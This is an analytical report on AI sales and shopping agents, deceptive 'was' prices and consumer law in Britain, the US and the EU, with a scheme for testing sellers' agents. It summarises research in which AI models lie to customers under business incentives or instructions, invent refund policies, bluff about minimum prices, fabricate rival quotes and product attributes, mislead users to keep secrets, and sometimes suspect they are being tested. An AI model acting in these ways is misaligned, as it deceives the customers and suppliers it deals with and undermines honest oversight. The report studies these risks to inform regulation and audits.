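| Model | Lied with only a business incentive | Lied when told to |
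|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.6% | 35.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.4% | 87.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 35.9% | 87.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 44.2% | 96.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.1% | 85.9% |

On average, the 18 models lied in about 24% of cases with the incentive alone and 69% with the instruction. Gemini 2.5 Flash readily lies when a business asks it to, but rarely otherwise. Even if a seller never asks for lies, DeepSeek V4 Pro could still tell them about half the time.

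Newer models weren't reliably more honest. With only the incentive in place, Gemini 3.5 Flash lied far more often than Gemini 2.5 Flash, and DeepSeek V4 Pro lied more often than V3.2.

Most of these cases concerned refunds, insurance claims and debts, not sales. The subscription cancellation case most closely resembles the dark patterns that consumer law targets. In that case, the agent invented a policy in 95% of its lies and used coercion in 90%, though these figures include the runs in which it had orders to lie.

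Some tests provide even less evidence about ordinary selling. *DarkBench* (2025) tests 14 models for dark patterns, using 660 prompts designed to elicit them. A high score would show that the behaviour can be provoked, but not that a shop's customers would encounter it.

### Bluffs, deadlines and false quotes

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had five models bargain over cheap groceries such as rice and soap, with the same model playing both buyer and seller. Each side had a reservation price. The researchers varied who knew the other side's reservation price and ran 80 negotiations per model for each variation. Another model scored honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against one's own interest).

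Agents that knew both limits scored between 1.0 and 1.3 when the other side didn't, where 1 means misleading but technically true. In one negotiation, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller went further and claimed a minimum price about $1 above its real one. A shop makes the same kind of false claim when it says "I can't go below £800" but would take £700.

The bluffing didn't get sellers a better price. When only the seller knew both sides' price limits, the buyer still captured 58% to 70% of the gap between them, because buyers opened with very low offers and sellers conceded too much.

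When the researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its profit as a seller, its prices rose by 35% to 47% of the gap between the two limits. Its honesty score fell by up to 0.72 points, although they had not rewarded it for deception. In one version, the average price exceeded the most that the buyer should have paid. When the researchers removed the written messages, the trained seller still got high prices but closed as few as 2.5% of deals, down from 63%. The messages seem to have mattered mainly because they got buyers to accept.

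Other attempts to optimise sellers have produced familiar sales tactics. *EvoEmo* (2025) searched for emotional strategies that raise a negotiator's payoff, and its sellers made false claims about demand and threatened to raise the price unless the buyer committed within five rounds. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a competition between AI negotiators in which warmth was important to performance, even though the other side was software.

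*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found almost the opposite problem in older models. AI sellers running on several small GPT models often revealed their lowest acceptable price early, against instructions. A business using the models in the 2026 experiments has less reason to worry about that and more to worry about what the models say instead.

The longest tests come from Andon Labs, a company that studies how AI agents run businesses. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the company's simulation, in which an agent runs a vending machine business for a year, setting prices and dealing with suppliers who may try to exploit it. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview used deceptive practices such as lying about paying refunds, but Opus 4.8 dropped nearly all of them except price-fixing.

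The improvement didn't carry over to later models. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier it had "a competing distributor quoting lower". TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 also fabricated competitors' quotes, and paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across six simulations. Both models told these lies as buyers dealing with suppliers, but a sales agent could tell a customer a very similar lie about a rival bidder.

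### False claims that may be mistakes

In the competitive version of the simulation, rival agents email one another. Li, Acquisti and colleagues analysed 2,583 of these emails from 13 models in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026). The agents were told to run their business profitably but were not told how to behave. The researchers classified 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, meaning they contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or a proposal to collude. False factual claims made up about two thirds of these, or 8% of all emails.

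Many of those claims may have been careless. All 137 false claims about payments contradicted a ledger that the agent could consult, and in 73% of cases the agent had consulted it within the previous simulated day. When agents made false factual claims, summaries of their reasoning almost never showed an intention to mislead, although a summary can omit such an intention. A shop could be liable for such claims whether they were careless or deliberate.

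A recent misaligned email from the other side also raised the odds of a misaligned reply from the agent by 65%. If the same is true in shops, a customer who exaggerates a rival's offer may make the sales agent less honest, but no consumers took part in this experiment.

These studies provide evidence of false minimum prices, false rival quotes and false claims about demand. None tested whether an agent told to maximise revenue would invent a "was" price. Models that invent refund policies probably sometimes invent "was" prices too, but how often is unknown.

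### Do honesty instructions work?

In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) told AI merchants to be honest when writing product listings in competition with rivals. The models still had fabrication rates of 63% to 80%, adding attributes such as "fully waterproof" that the product didn't have. No wording of the instruction worked reliably for every model.

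Those rates are probably higher than a careful retailer would see. The four models were small or fairly old. Each merchant also saw its rivals' listings but only some of its own product's real attributes, so it had a reason to add something and could fill the gaps by guessing. A shop can reduce the guessing by giving its agent the full specification.

The models fabricated much less when fabrication led to complaints, a lower rating and lost sales, and a short note prompted the merchant to reconsider what might have caused the loss. Merely stating the rating rule in the prompt didn't produce the same self-correction.

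El and Zou (2025) found in *Moloch's Bargain* that training models to sell can increase misrepresentation even when they have explicit instructions to stay truthful. They generated pairs of sales pitches for electronics, asked simulated customers which they preferred, and trained two small models on the preferred pitches. The paper highlights a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, which is a relative increase for one model, Llama 3.1 8B, from 2.3% to 2.6% of pitches. For the other model, one training method raised the rate from 0.9% to 1.4% while barely improving sales.

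Agents may also mislead people when they have a secret to keep. Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026), in *Trilemma*, gave office assistants a private reason to keep their user away from a colleague, and told them not to reveal private information. Of the 135 agents that tried to keep the user away, 107 gave a false or misleading explanation, although nobody had told them to deceive. A similar conflict could arise when a shop tells its agent to keep the minimum price secret and a customer asks for the lowest price it would accept.

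Honesty may also reduce sales, which would give sellers a reason not to insist on it. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) gave sales agents 20 different personalities, from "sell at all costs" to valuing long-term relationships, and found that the more honest ones got lower sales scores. But those scores came from another model's opinion of the product after reading the conversation, and didn't measure purchases, returns or repeat business.

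### Human buyers

The strongest evidence on people comes from two preregistered experiments with 2,012 American e-book readers, reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). Each participant chose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, using either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The researchers secretly made a random fifth of the books "sponsored", so someone choosing at random would pick one 20% of the time.

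| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy at spotting the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

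Chatting by itself made little difference, but a chatbot given a sales objective had nearly three times the influence of the search page. The warning and labels didn't reduce this influence by a statistically significant amount. This weakens the case for laws that rely on disclosure, though a label identifying who paid for a recommendation isn't the same as a notice about how a seller set a price.

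The chatbots made outright fabrications only about three percentage points more often when describing sponsored books than when describing other books. The tactics most strongly associated with success were adding caveats to the other books and describing them blandly. A test that checks only for false statements would miss most of this, since every caveat could be accurate. The association doesn't prove that these tactics caused the choices, because the models chose when to use them.

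Participants expected to receive the book free, however, so the experiment measured which book they chose and not what they would pay. The nearest thing to a price was an offer to swap the book for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept their book in each group, with no significant differences, so the chatbot changed which book people picked without detectably changing how much they valued it. Salvi and colleagues take the similar rates as a sign that persuasion produced genuine conviction. They could equally mean that most people didn't care much about the book, since about two thirds preferred a dollar to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40.

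El and Zou also checked their results on people, who preferred the trained model's product descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. Most of that lead must have come from something other than lying, such as better writing, because training had added misrepresentations to only about 0.3% of pitches.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a week-long marketplace, AI agents traded for real money on behalf of the company's San Francisco staff. VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that 69 employees took part and that the deals were worth just over $4,000. On average, agents running on the stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, sold items for $2.68 more and bought them for $2.45 less than agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5. The average deal was about $22, so $2.68 is a difference of roughly 12%. People with the weaker agent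 didn't clearly notice their disadvantage.

A better bargaining agent can probably change real prices. But this was a small pilot in which software negotiated for both sides, and the difference may have come from skill alone.

None of these experiments randomly assigned human shoppers to an honest or a deceptive AI sales agent and measured what they paid with their own money. The evidence that false price claims cost people money comes from shop labels and checkout pages. A false "was" price would probably also work in a chat, but people might trust a chatbot more or less than a label. A large retailer could test this in a week, much as StubHub did with its fees, but it would have little reason to publish a result that showed customers overpaying.

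### Language models as buyers

The numbers a buyer's agent reads can sway it, even though it doesn't get tired or embarrassed. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) tested six open models and found that anchors mostly pulled their answers in the expected direction, by amounts that varied a lot between models. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which confident models resisted anchors and unsure models were susceptible, whether or not their original answers were right. A buyer's agent that has looked up what a mattress costs elsewhere may therefore be safer than one that has only a vague idea.

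Better reasoning also seems unlikely to remove anchoring. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), the reasoning version of a model family was never less biased than the ordinary version. Asking models to restate the anchor before answering reduced its average effect on all five test questions, but the effect increased for one model and the result wasn't statistically significant.

Anchors can even help a buyer. The uninformed agents in the grocery experiment did well because they started from their own price expectations and made opening offers beyond the other side's real limit in about two thirds of negotiations. A buyer's agent that holds to a favourable starting price may do better than one that carefully considers what the seller says.

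Sponsorship is easier to counter. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) found that when the user asked for a table, in a request of about thirty tokens, all twelve models tested stopped favouring sponsored products, except those that could harm the user. The request may work because it makes the model describe every option in the same way, which would prevent the selective neglect that worked so well on the e-book readers.

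Buyer's agents also have to deal with fraud. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) includes 576 simulated suppliers, of which 152 are dishonest. Thirty of the dishonest ones fake urgency by mentioning a last batch, a price rise next week or three rival buyers. An agent could spot these suppliers by how they bargain, because those running scams before the deal lowered their price by at most 1.7% per counter-offer, while honest ones lowered theirs by 4% to 10%. Suppliers who planned to send defective goods or leave goods out haggled like honest ones. Small concessions may not reveal fraud outside the simulation, because a real fraudster could start at a higher price and concede more.

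Researchers have also built mock shops to study how agents choose. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) uses one to randomise what a shopping agent sees and measure how its choices change. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is designed to test whether search rankings, the order in which offers arrive, or fake credentials sway agents. A seller could run the same experiments to find which layout works best on a popular shopping agent. Because many shoppers may use the same model, a trick that works on one shopper's agent could work on all of theirs.

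### From simulations to shops

Most of the bargaining experiments have a model on each side, so their prices are a poor guide to what people would pay. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Manning and colleagues, 2025) compared 216 people with several models in the same trading games. The models made cautious, generous proposals that other models usually accepted. People proposed trades that followed norms of fairness, but other players rejected them more often. A tactic that works on a model may annoy a person enough to make them leave.

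How often an agent lies in experiments probably carries over to real sales better than how often its lies work. In KnownLieBench, the customer's initial trust had almost no effect on how often models lied. But among the models that lied most, the success rate of lies told under the incentive alone rose from 18% with distrustful customers to 58% with trusting ones. The researchers decided how the simulated customers' trust worked, so those success rates are weak evidence about actual shoppers.

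Models may also behave differently because they suspect a test, a suspicion Taraz and colleagues often saw in their models' written reasoning. An agent that thinks its customers are imaginary might lie more freely, or it might behave unusually well because it expects to be checked. Real deployments avoid this problem, but the published ones had unusual customers. The seven vending machines in Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) stood in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, and Project Deal's traders all worked for Anthropic.

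Finally, the software in the experiments may not resemble what shops deploy. General-purpose assistants tend to show alternatives and admit when a product doesn't fit, so *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) argues that merchants need a separate agent with an openly commercial role. In the tournament in *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026), language models lost most of their comparisons with the two strongest negotiating programs, neither of which was a language model. A shop might therefore have a program like that set each offer and use the language model only to talk. Such an agent might bargain much harder than the models in these experiments while making the same kinds of false statements.

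## Who answers for an agent's claims, and whom the law protects when software buys

Models in experiments have invented refund policies, minimum prices and rival quotes. When a shop's agent makes up something similar, an enforcer has to decide who is responsible. It may also have to decide what the seller believed and who was misled. The first question is hard to answer if software set the price, and the second if software read the claim.

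### The seller answers as it would for an employee

The CMA's guidance of 9 March 2026 makes a business responsible for its AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplies the agent. If a rented chatbot falsely tells a customer that a mattress used to cost £1,000, the shop can't escape responsibility by blaming the supplier. The shop might recover its losses from the supplier under their contract, but it is still answerable to the customer and the regulator.

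The guidance expects the business to train, test, monitor and correct its agent. Before launch, the business should work out what data the agent needs and how to prompt it so that it doesn't mislead customers by what it says or leaves out. After launch, someone with appropriate experience should regularly review its conversations. If the agent keeps getting things wrong, the business should quickly change its prompts or workflows, especially if it talks to many people or to vulnerable ones.

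A business that follows these steps is still responsible if its agent breaks the law. Ignoring them could be expensive, because the CMA held the AA to guidance it had already published and could do the same with a seller that never tested its agent.

The comparison with an employee works less well for monitoring. A shop that catches a salesman inventing old prices can retrain him, and only his own customers were affected. A fault in an AI sales agent can affect every customer at once, and it can also be rare enough to escape notice. Suppose an agent has 50,000 conversations a month and invents a "was" price in 50 of them. Staff who read a random 500 conversations have about a 60% chance of seeing none of the 50. Complaints won't make up for this, since customers seldom know that an old price was false.

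The guidance also tells businesses to keep "a human in the loop", actively checking the agent's decisions. Its examples describe regular reviews, and it can't sensibly require a person to approve every message in a negotiation. A small shop that rents an agent can change the agent's instructions but probably can't retrain the model. Since instructions to be honest don't work reliably, the shop may have to prevent the agent from making some claims at all.

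Responsibility is less clear when a shop sells through another company's assistant. Walmart's customers in the United States can browse and buy its products inside ChatGPT and Gemini, according to *AI shopping agents*, a briefing by the law firm CMS. Suppose a retailer's data correctly gives a mattress's list price as 1,000, and the assistant tells a shopper that it "was 1,000". The assistant has turned the retailer's correct figure into a false claim about a past price. CMS thinks Britain's 2024 Act is broad enough to cover the company behind the assistant if the assistant misinterprets a retailer's information and this changes what the average consumer buys. Whether the retailer would be liable too presumably depends on whether the assistant was acting on its behalf.

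### Whose belief counts when software sets the price?

Some tests also depend on the seller's state of mind. In the Emma case, the High Court gave weight to whether the company had expected significant sales at its full prices. Canada's time test requires good faith. Suppose pricing software offers a mattress at £1,000 for 60 days and then cuts the price to £750, and an AI sales agent announces the saving. To decide whether the seller believed the £1,000 price was genuine, a court could consider what the staff thought, the software's forecast or what the agent wrote.

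The traditional answer is the staff, because a company's beliefs are usually those of the people who run it. This works if a manager chose the £1,000 figure. But if software reprices 40,000 products every night, the manager may have approved only an instruction to maximise yearly profit. She can sincerely say that the company's mattresses are good value without having considered whether anyone would pay £1,000 for this one.

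The judge in the Officers Club case required an honest belief that the price was appropriate, and a company with no belief about the price doesn't seem to meet that requirement. But an enforcer normally has to prove its case, as the CMA did against Emma. That would be hard if a company's staff know very little about its prices, so the company has a reason to keep them ignorant.

The forecast is the closest thing the software has to an expectation. If it predicted 5 sales at £1,000 and 100 at £750, the company would struggle to argue later that it had expected healthy sales at full price, unless someone had a good reason to think the forecast was wrong. A forecast also has an advantage over a witness statement like the one from Emma's founder, because the software produced it before the sales and before anyone had a legal case to argue.

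Some pricing software doesn't make such a forecast. It may predict only total profit, or it may have learned by trial and error that raising a price before a promotion works, without recording why. A seller could run three forecasting models and keep the most optimistic result. Even a forecast made in good faith doesn't settle whether 5 sales out of 105 are significant.

An investigator could also rerun the software on the assumption that nobody may later mention the £1,000 price. If it then sets the price at £800, the extra £200 was there to make the discount look bigger. That would be strong evidence against the seller, because under the FTC's guides a seller can't rely on a high price it set in order to create a later comparison.

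The experiment wouldn't be conclusive elsewhere. The honest seller in Armstrong and Chen's model also raises its first price to impress later customers, but some people still pay that price. The Officers Club judge did not object to planned discounts as such. The experiment can show why the software set a price of £1,000, but a court might still want to know how many sales the seller expected.

An agent's own words are the worst evidence of what the seller believed about a price. If a customer asks why the mattress used to cost £1,000, the agent might reply, "We expected it to sell well at that price." But the agent probably had no part in setting the price, and models sometimes invent explanations that suit the business. The conversation log can still show what information the seller's systems held when the agent made a claim. For example, it might show that the agent looked up the sales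 figures, saw that nobody had paid £1,000, and then wrote "people were paying £1,000 last month".

The forecast and what the staff did about it therefore seem the best starting point, but a court would have to choose which date's forecast to use. A forecast of 40 full-price sales at launch might fall to 2 by the third week, as data come in showing that customers aren't buying. Human managers can claim that they hadn't noticed, but a company whose software updates its forecast every night will find that harder to claim.

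### Asking for evidence instead

A rule based on substantiation, meaning the evidence the seller held before making a claim, could avoid most of these problems. The FTC already expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for objective claims before making them, and the ASA expects British advertisers to hold documentary evidence.

To support the claim "was £1,000", the seller would need evidence of the dates when the mattress was offered at that price and the number sold at it. If few sold, the seller would also need evidence that the price was realistic, such as competitors' prices for comparable mattresses. Either a person or a program can compile this evidence. A seller without it can't make the claim, so the seller no longer benefits from keeping staff ignorant.

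Anyone who replaces a test of belief with a requirement of substantiation still has to decide how much evidence is enough, or let a court decide afterwards. If 5 sales out of 105 are too few to make a price genuine, keeping a record of them doesn't make it genuine.

The evidence also has to match the claim, and an AI sales agent words each claim seconds before the customer reads it. A price log may support "we offered this at £1,000 until May", but not "most people paid £1,000" or "you won't find it cheaper". Advertisers can check the evidence for a slogan before they print it, but a seller using an AI agent would have to restrict the agent to claims that the seller's evidence supports, or check every message before sending it.

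Requiring substantiation can also change the result of a case. In the High Court's example of the unnoticed competitor, the discount was fair at first because Emma genuinely believed in the £1,000 figure. Under a substantiation test applied on the day of the advert, it would probably be unfair, because the file would contain a cheaper competitor and no sales. That may well be better for buyers, but it makes the rule stricter as well as easier to apply.

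Having evidence for a false statement doesn't excuse it either. Suppose the price log records £1,000 for a mattress, but a checkout fault let every customer buy it for £900. The seller had good evidence for its claim and still misled people. In Britain, the evidence might reduce the penalty but wouldn't make the claim lawful.

Introductory offers are also hard to assess. When a seller advertises "£750 now, £1,000 from June", no one has had the chance to pay the higher price, so the only possible evidence is a forecast. The enforcer must again ask what the seller expected, although it can at least demand reasons.

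### When software reads the claim

So far, the customer has been a person. The CMA research paper *Agentic AI and consumers* (March 2026) found that most AI for consumers still worked as a tool that left people to act for themselves. If a buyer's agent finds three mattresses and reports that one "was £1,000", the buyer reads the claim and may rely on it. Consumer law applies much as usual, except that if the claim is wrong, either the seller or the agent could have made the mistake.

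The law is harder to apply when the agent also makes the purchase. CMS gives the example of someone who tells an agent to buy a blue XL T-shirt from any shop for £30 to £40 and never approves the particular shirt. British rules require the shop to give the consumer the main details and the total price directly before the order. The firm suggests that giving this information to the agent instead could perhaps be acceptable, but calls the position uncertain and untested.

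Law professors Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher argue in The Regulatory Review's *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers* that false advertising law, compulsory disclosures and trademarks all assume that a person deliberates at some point in the transaction. That assumption may fail once software chooses what to buy and when. They also worry that dominant retailers will control the leading agents and steer people towards their own goods. A biased algorithm presented as neutral may be harder to detect than a biased salesperson.

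EU law requires a website to have a button that makes clear the buyer is agreeing to pay, but an agent that orders directly through a shop's computer systems bypasses the button. Busch (2026) writes in *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* that it is unclear whether the agent can accept the obligation to pay on the consumer's behalf or has to go back and ask. Busch wrote the paper for the think tank CERRE, after discussions with regulators, campaigners and companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.

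These examples are a good reason to rewrite rules about buttons and prominence, which exist because people overlook things, but they don't show that the ban on false statements fails too. Suppose a man sends his sister to buy a mattress, and the shop lies to her about the mattress's old price. He has bought it because of a lie, even though he never heard the lie. It would be odd if the shop escaped liability because he had delegated the shopping, and it isn't obvious why delegating it to software should be different.

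The test in British law is how the average consumer would react, and there is no agreed average for software. Models differ in how strongly an anchor price influences them, and Busch calls their resistance to dark patterns a "plausible but unproven benefit". They also have weaknesses that people don't. For example, changes to a product photo that no human would notice can alter what the software recognises. A hidden instruction to prefer one mattress isn't a false statement about the mattress, so a ban on lying may not cover it. CERRE's summary of *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* concludes that EU law protects people from dark patterns but gives their agents no equivalent protection.

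### Could buyers' agents protect people better than rules?

A more optimistic view is that a good buyer's agent would protect people better than more rules would. Regulators ban sales tricks one at a time, and sellers keep finding new ones. An agent could visit every shop, add up all the fees and compare the final prices, which would make drip pricing pointless. Workers have unions and investors have brokers, but ordinary shoppers have rarely had anyone to act for them, because hiring a person would cost more than it saved.

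This depends on the agent being able to access online shops. Amazon won a preliminary injunction against Comet, a shopping agent from the AI company Perplexity, but a US appeals court overturned it about three months before the EU published its proposal, according to Legal 500. The court held that, on the evidence so far, the person who directs the agent is the one accessing Amazon's systems under the federal computer fraud law. The ruling treats the agent as acting for its user, as the example of the sister does, though the case wasn't about deception.

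The agent also has to act in its user's interest. An agent that earns commission from sellers has an incentive to recommend whatever pays best, and its user may not be able to tell. Bartholomew and Becher propose standardised labels, checked by outside auditors, that show which sources an agent consults, how it weighs them and whether it favours affiliated sellers. They would also let people move their shopping history to a rival agent and switch automation off. In its guidance, Britain's CMA already expects an AI service that compares deals to disclose how much of the market it searched, how it ranks results and any links with suppliers.

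### What the Digital Fairness Act would do

The EU's proposed act addresses loyalty more directly. Article 26 would apply to businesses that offer consumers software capable of concluding contracts for them, including a retailer's own shopping assistant. On first use, the consumer would have to choose between three settings:

- approving every contract,
- approving only some, such as those above a maximum price, or
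- letting the agent buy without approval.

They could change the setting at any time. Dolejš explains that when the agent does ask for approval, it would first have to give key information, including the price and the trader's identity. The same article cites the law firm Bristows, which thinks the definition may also cover simple shopping tools that follow fixed rules.

If the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has any conflict of interest with the merchant, the agent would have to disclose this and get the consumer's approval, whatever setting the consumer had chosen. Legal 500 points out that an agent funded by subscriptions could therefore act alone, while one funded by commissions would need approval.

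That gives providers a good reason to avoid commissions, but the disclosure may do less to protect users who see it. In the e-book experiment, a warning and "Sponsored" labels didn't significantly reduce a persuasive chatbot's influence. It is also unclear how the rule would apply to a retailer's own assistant, since the retailer has an interest in every sale the assistant proposes. If that counts as a conflict, the assistant could never buy anything without approval.

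### A discount that only software sees

Suppose a seller's web page shows a mattress at £750 with no discount. The data the seller sends to buyers' agents adds a previous price of £1,000, which the seller never charged. A woman tells her agent to buy a good firm mattress for under £800 without asking her again. The agent would otherwise have chosen an equally good one for £700, but it buys the £750 mattress because of the apparent saving. She pays £50 more than she needed to and never sees the false price.

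| Rule | Would it cover the seller's false price? |
|---|---|
| British ban on misleading actions | Probably, if a court treats the agent's choice as the buyer's decision |
| American ban on deception | Probably, on the same condition |
| American ban on unfairness | Possibly, if the losses add up and buyers couldn't reasonably avoid them |
| EU 30-day rule | Yes, if the data counts as announcing a price reduction |
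| Proposed Article 26 | No, because it regulates the agent's provider |

Unfairness may suit this case better than one involving a pushy chatbot, because the woman couldn't see the claim and so had no chance to reject it. The seller could reply that she might have avoided the loss by asking to approve the purchase, but the approval screen might have shown only the £750 price and the seller's name.

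The effect of a false price may be easier to prove for software than for a person. An investigator can give the same agent the same task a hundred times with the false price and a hundred times without it. If the agent chooses the £750 mattress 60 times with the false price and 30 times without, the false price clearly affected its choice. A human shopper can't repeat the task this way, because they would remember the earlier attempts. But the investigator would need the version of the agent that made the purchase, and providers often replace their models.

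Bartholomew and Becher's argument is therefore only partly right about this case. Nobody deliberated over the £1,000 price, but the lie still cost a person money, and courts could apply the law to it by treating her agent's choice as hers. Their proposed labels might show that the agent gives weight to discounts, but not that this discount was false.

On the optimistic view, there is a simpler remedy. The agent's provider could delete every "was" price from the data before the model reads it, which no human shopper can do with a price tag. The agent would lose some evidence of quality, since a genuine past price can be informative, but it could use independent price records and reviews instead. A false "was" price would then have no effect on agents whose providers delete these prices.

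The EU proposal fits the case less well. The agent would have had to stop and ask the woman if the seller had paid the provider a commission, but the seller lied and paid nothing, so the agent can go ahead. Article 27 would also relax the duty to provide information when both sides use automated systems. But the proposal's recitals state that people who use an agent keep their consumer rights, which supports treating a lie to the agent as a lie to its user. Sibony and colleagues leave open whether the proposal protects consumers well enough where AI agents are involved. An explicit ban on misleading a buyer's agent would settle the question, and the European Law Institute has already drafted a model rule against online interfaces that distort how such agents work.

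The woman may also have trouble getting her £50 back. She can probably return the mattress, but she has no reason to unless she learns that the price was false. According to CMS, her agent's provider can't exclude all liability to her under British law, but relying on a seller's lie isn't necessarily a fault in the agent. Busch finds that EU consumer law gives little guidance on how to divide such losses between the consumer, the provider and the seller. Here the seller should pay, since it invented the price and its own records show that it never charged £1,000.

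## Turning the rules into tests for an AI sales agent

A price log can prove that a shop never charged £1,000 for a mattress, but it can't show that an agent nagged someone or took advantage of their bad day. Anyone testing an AI sales agent, whether the seller, its supplier or a regulator, needs three kinds of check:

- **Record checks** compare a claim with data, such as the price history, the fees that applied or the stock count.
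- **Transcript checks** search the conversation for a forbidden act, such as adding a fee after quoting a price or repeating an offer after a refusal.
- **Effect checks** measure whether the agent misled buyers or distorted their choices, which takes experiments on people.

It is hard to tell from a transcript alone whether a claim is true. Li and colleagues studied emails between AI-run vending businesses and reviewed 24 decisions in which a program had found a claim false by comparing it with the simulation's logs. Nobody could have made any of those decisions from the email alone.

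The table applies the checks to the main rules. Its pass condition for repeated offers is stricter than current law, which would usually require an enforcer to show aggressive pressure.

| Rule | Check | Data to log | Pass condition | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU 30-day low | Record | Every public price, with dates | The agent measures the reduction from the lowest price in the 30 days before it | Whether "great price" announces a reduction |
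| Genuine "was" price (UK, US) | Record | Price history, sales at each price, forecasts, competitors' prices | The seller offered the price openly and recently, and made significant sales or honestly expected to | How long and how many sales are enough |
| Total price (UK) | Record and transcript | Every price quoted, and the charges that applied at that moment | Each quoted price includes all mandatory charges | Whether buyers can realistically avoid a charge |
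| Deadlines and stock | Record | End dates, stock counts, prices after the deadline | The claim matches the data, and the offer really ends | Whether "I wouldn't wait" implies a deadline |
| Claims about other buyers | Record | Completed sales, rival offers | The data support the claim | Which buyers are comparable |
| Consent to paid extras | Transcript | The basket after each message, the shopper's replies | The shopper clearly agrees before the agent adds each extra | Whether "yeah, go on" is a yes |
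| Repeated offers | Transcript | Refusals and later offers | The agent never repeats a refused offer without improving it | How big the improvement must be |
| New York pricing notice | Record and transcript | The data behind each price, the notice shown | The compulsory sentence accompanies every personalised price | Whether a haggled price is personalised |
| Undue influence, material distortion | Effect | Random groups, purchases, prices paid, returns | No fixed threshold exists | How large an effect is unlawful, and what caused it |

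The log has to record the data as they stood when the agent wrote each message, because prices and stock change. It should also record the agent's exact words. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* counted a false claim only if the AI judge supplied a quotation that matched a line in the transcript. That would be a sensible standard for inspectors too.

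### One sale, line by line

Suppose a British shop listed a mattress at £1,000 for the 90 days to 31 May and sold 12. On 1 June it cut the price to £800. By 20 June it had sold another 60, 22 of them at £800 and 38 for less after haggling. Delivery costs every customer £30. On 20 June, a shopper who has mentioned a bad back bargains with the shop's AI agent.

| What the shopper reads | What the evidence shows | Result |
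|---|---|---|
| "It was £1,000" | The shop listed it at £1,000 for 90 days and sold 12 | No check settles it |
| "It's £800 now" | It costs £830 with delivery | Fails |
| "Most people pay the £800" | 22 of 60 did | Fails |
| "The sale ends on Sunday" | The sales system gives Sunday, and the price is £1,000 again on Monday | Passes |
| "I wouldn't put it off with a back like yours" | The shopper did mention a bad back | No check settles it |
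| "Done, £760" | It costs £790 with delivery | Fails |
| Payment page: "£790, including £30 delivery" | The total is correct | Accurate, but too late |

The "was" price is the hardest line to assess. The EU's 30-day rule would allow it, because £1,000 was the lowest price in the 30 days before the cut. In Britain, it depends on whether 12 sales are significant, or whether the shop honestly expected more. The mattress sold about 22 times as fast after the cut, which raises doubts about the £1,000 price, but part of that increase may simply reflect a successful sale. (The 1:2 ratio that the High Court rejected would have settled the matter against the shop.)

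The remark about the shopper's back may be good advice, and on its own it's very unlikely to be undue influence. An experiment could show whether such remarks make people with bad backs buy sooner, but a court would still have to decide whether the agent had exploited them.

Software could find all three failures, but only with the right records. *IB-RL* (2026) includes an audit prompt for AI agents that sell cars by phone. It flags a fabrication only if the agent's claim contradicts a recorded fact about the vehicle. This rule avoids treating ordinary sales talk as deception, but it would miss a false claim that "most people pay the £800" because that claim isn't about the product. The mattress shop's checker therefore needs the sales ledger as well as the catalogue.

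### What 3,000 clean conversations prove

The CMA expects sellers to test their agents before using them. Suppose a seller runs 3,000 independent test conversations and finds no violations. If the agent's true violation rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰

This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%, so the seller can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than about 0.1%. At that rate, an agent would still break the rules in about 1,000 of every million sales. The true number may be much lower, even zero, but the test can't show that.

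Medical researchers use the same calculation for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the upper limit on the rate as roughly 3/*n* when none of *n* patients had the side effect and *n* is above 30.

| Test conversations without a violation | Upper limit on the rate | Violations this allows in a million sales |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
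| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

A seller that wants 99% confidence has to replace the 3 with about 4.6, so 3,000 conversations without a violation would still be consistent with a rate of up to about 1,500 violations per million conversations.

These limits assume independent conversations. If a seller runs 60 scripts 50 times each, and the agent responds to a given script in much the same way every time, the seller learns little more than it would from 60 conversations, and the upper limit is then nearer 5%.

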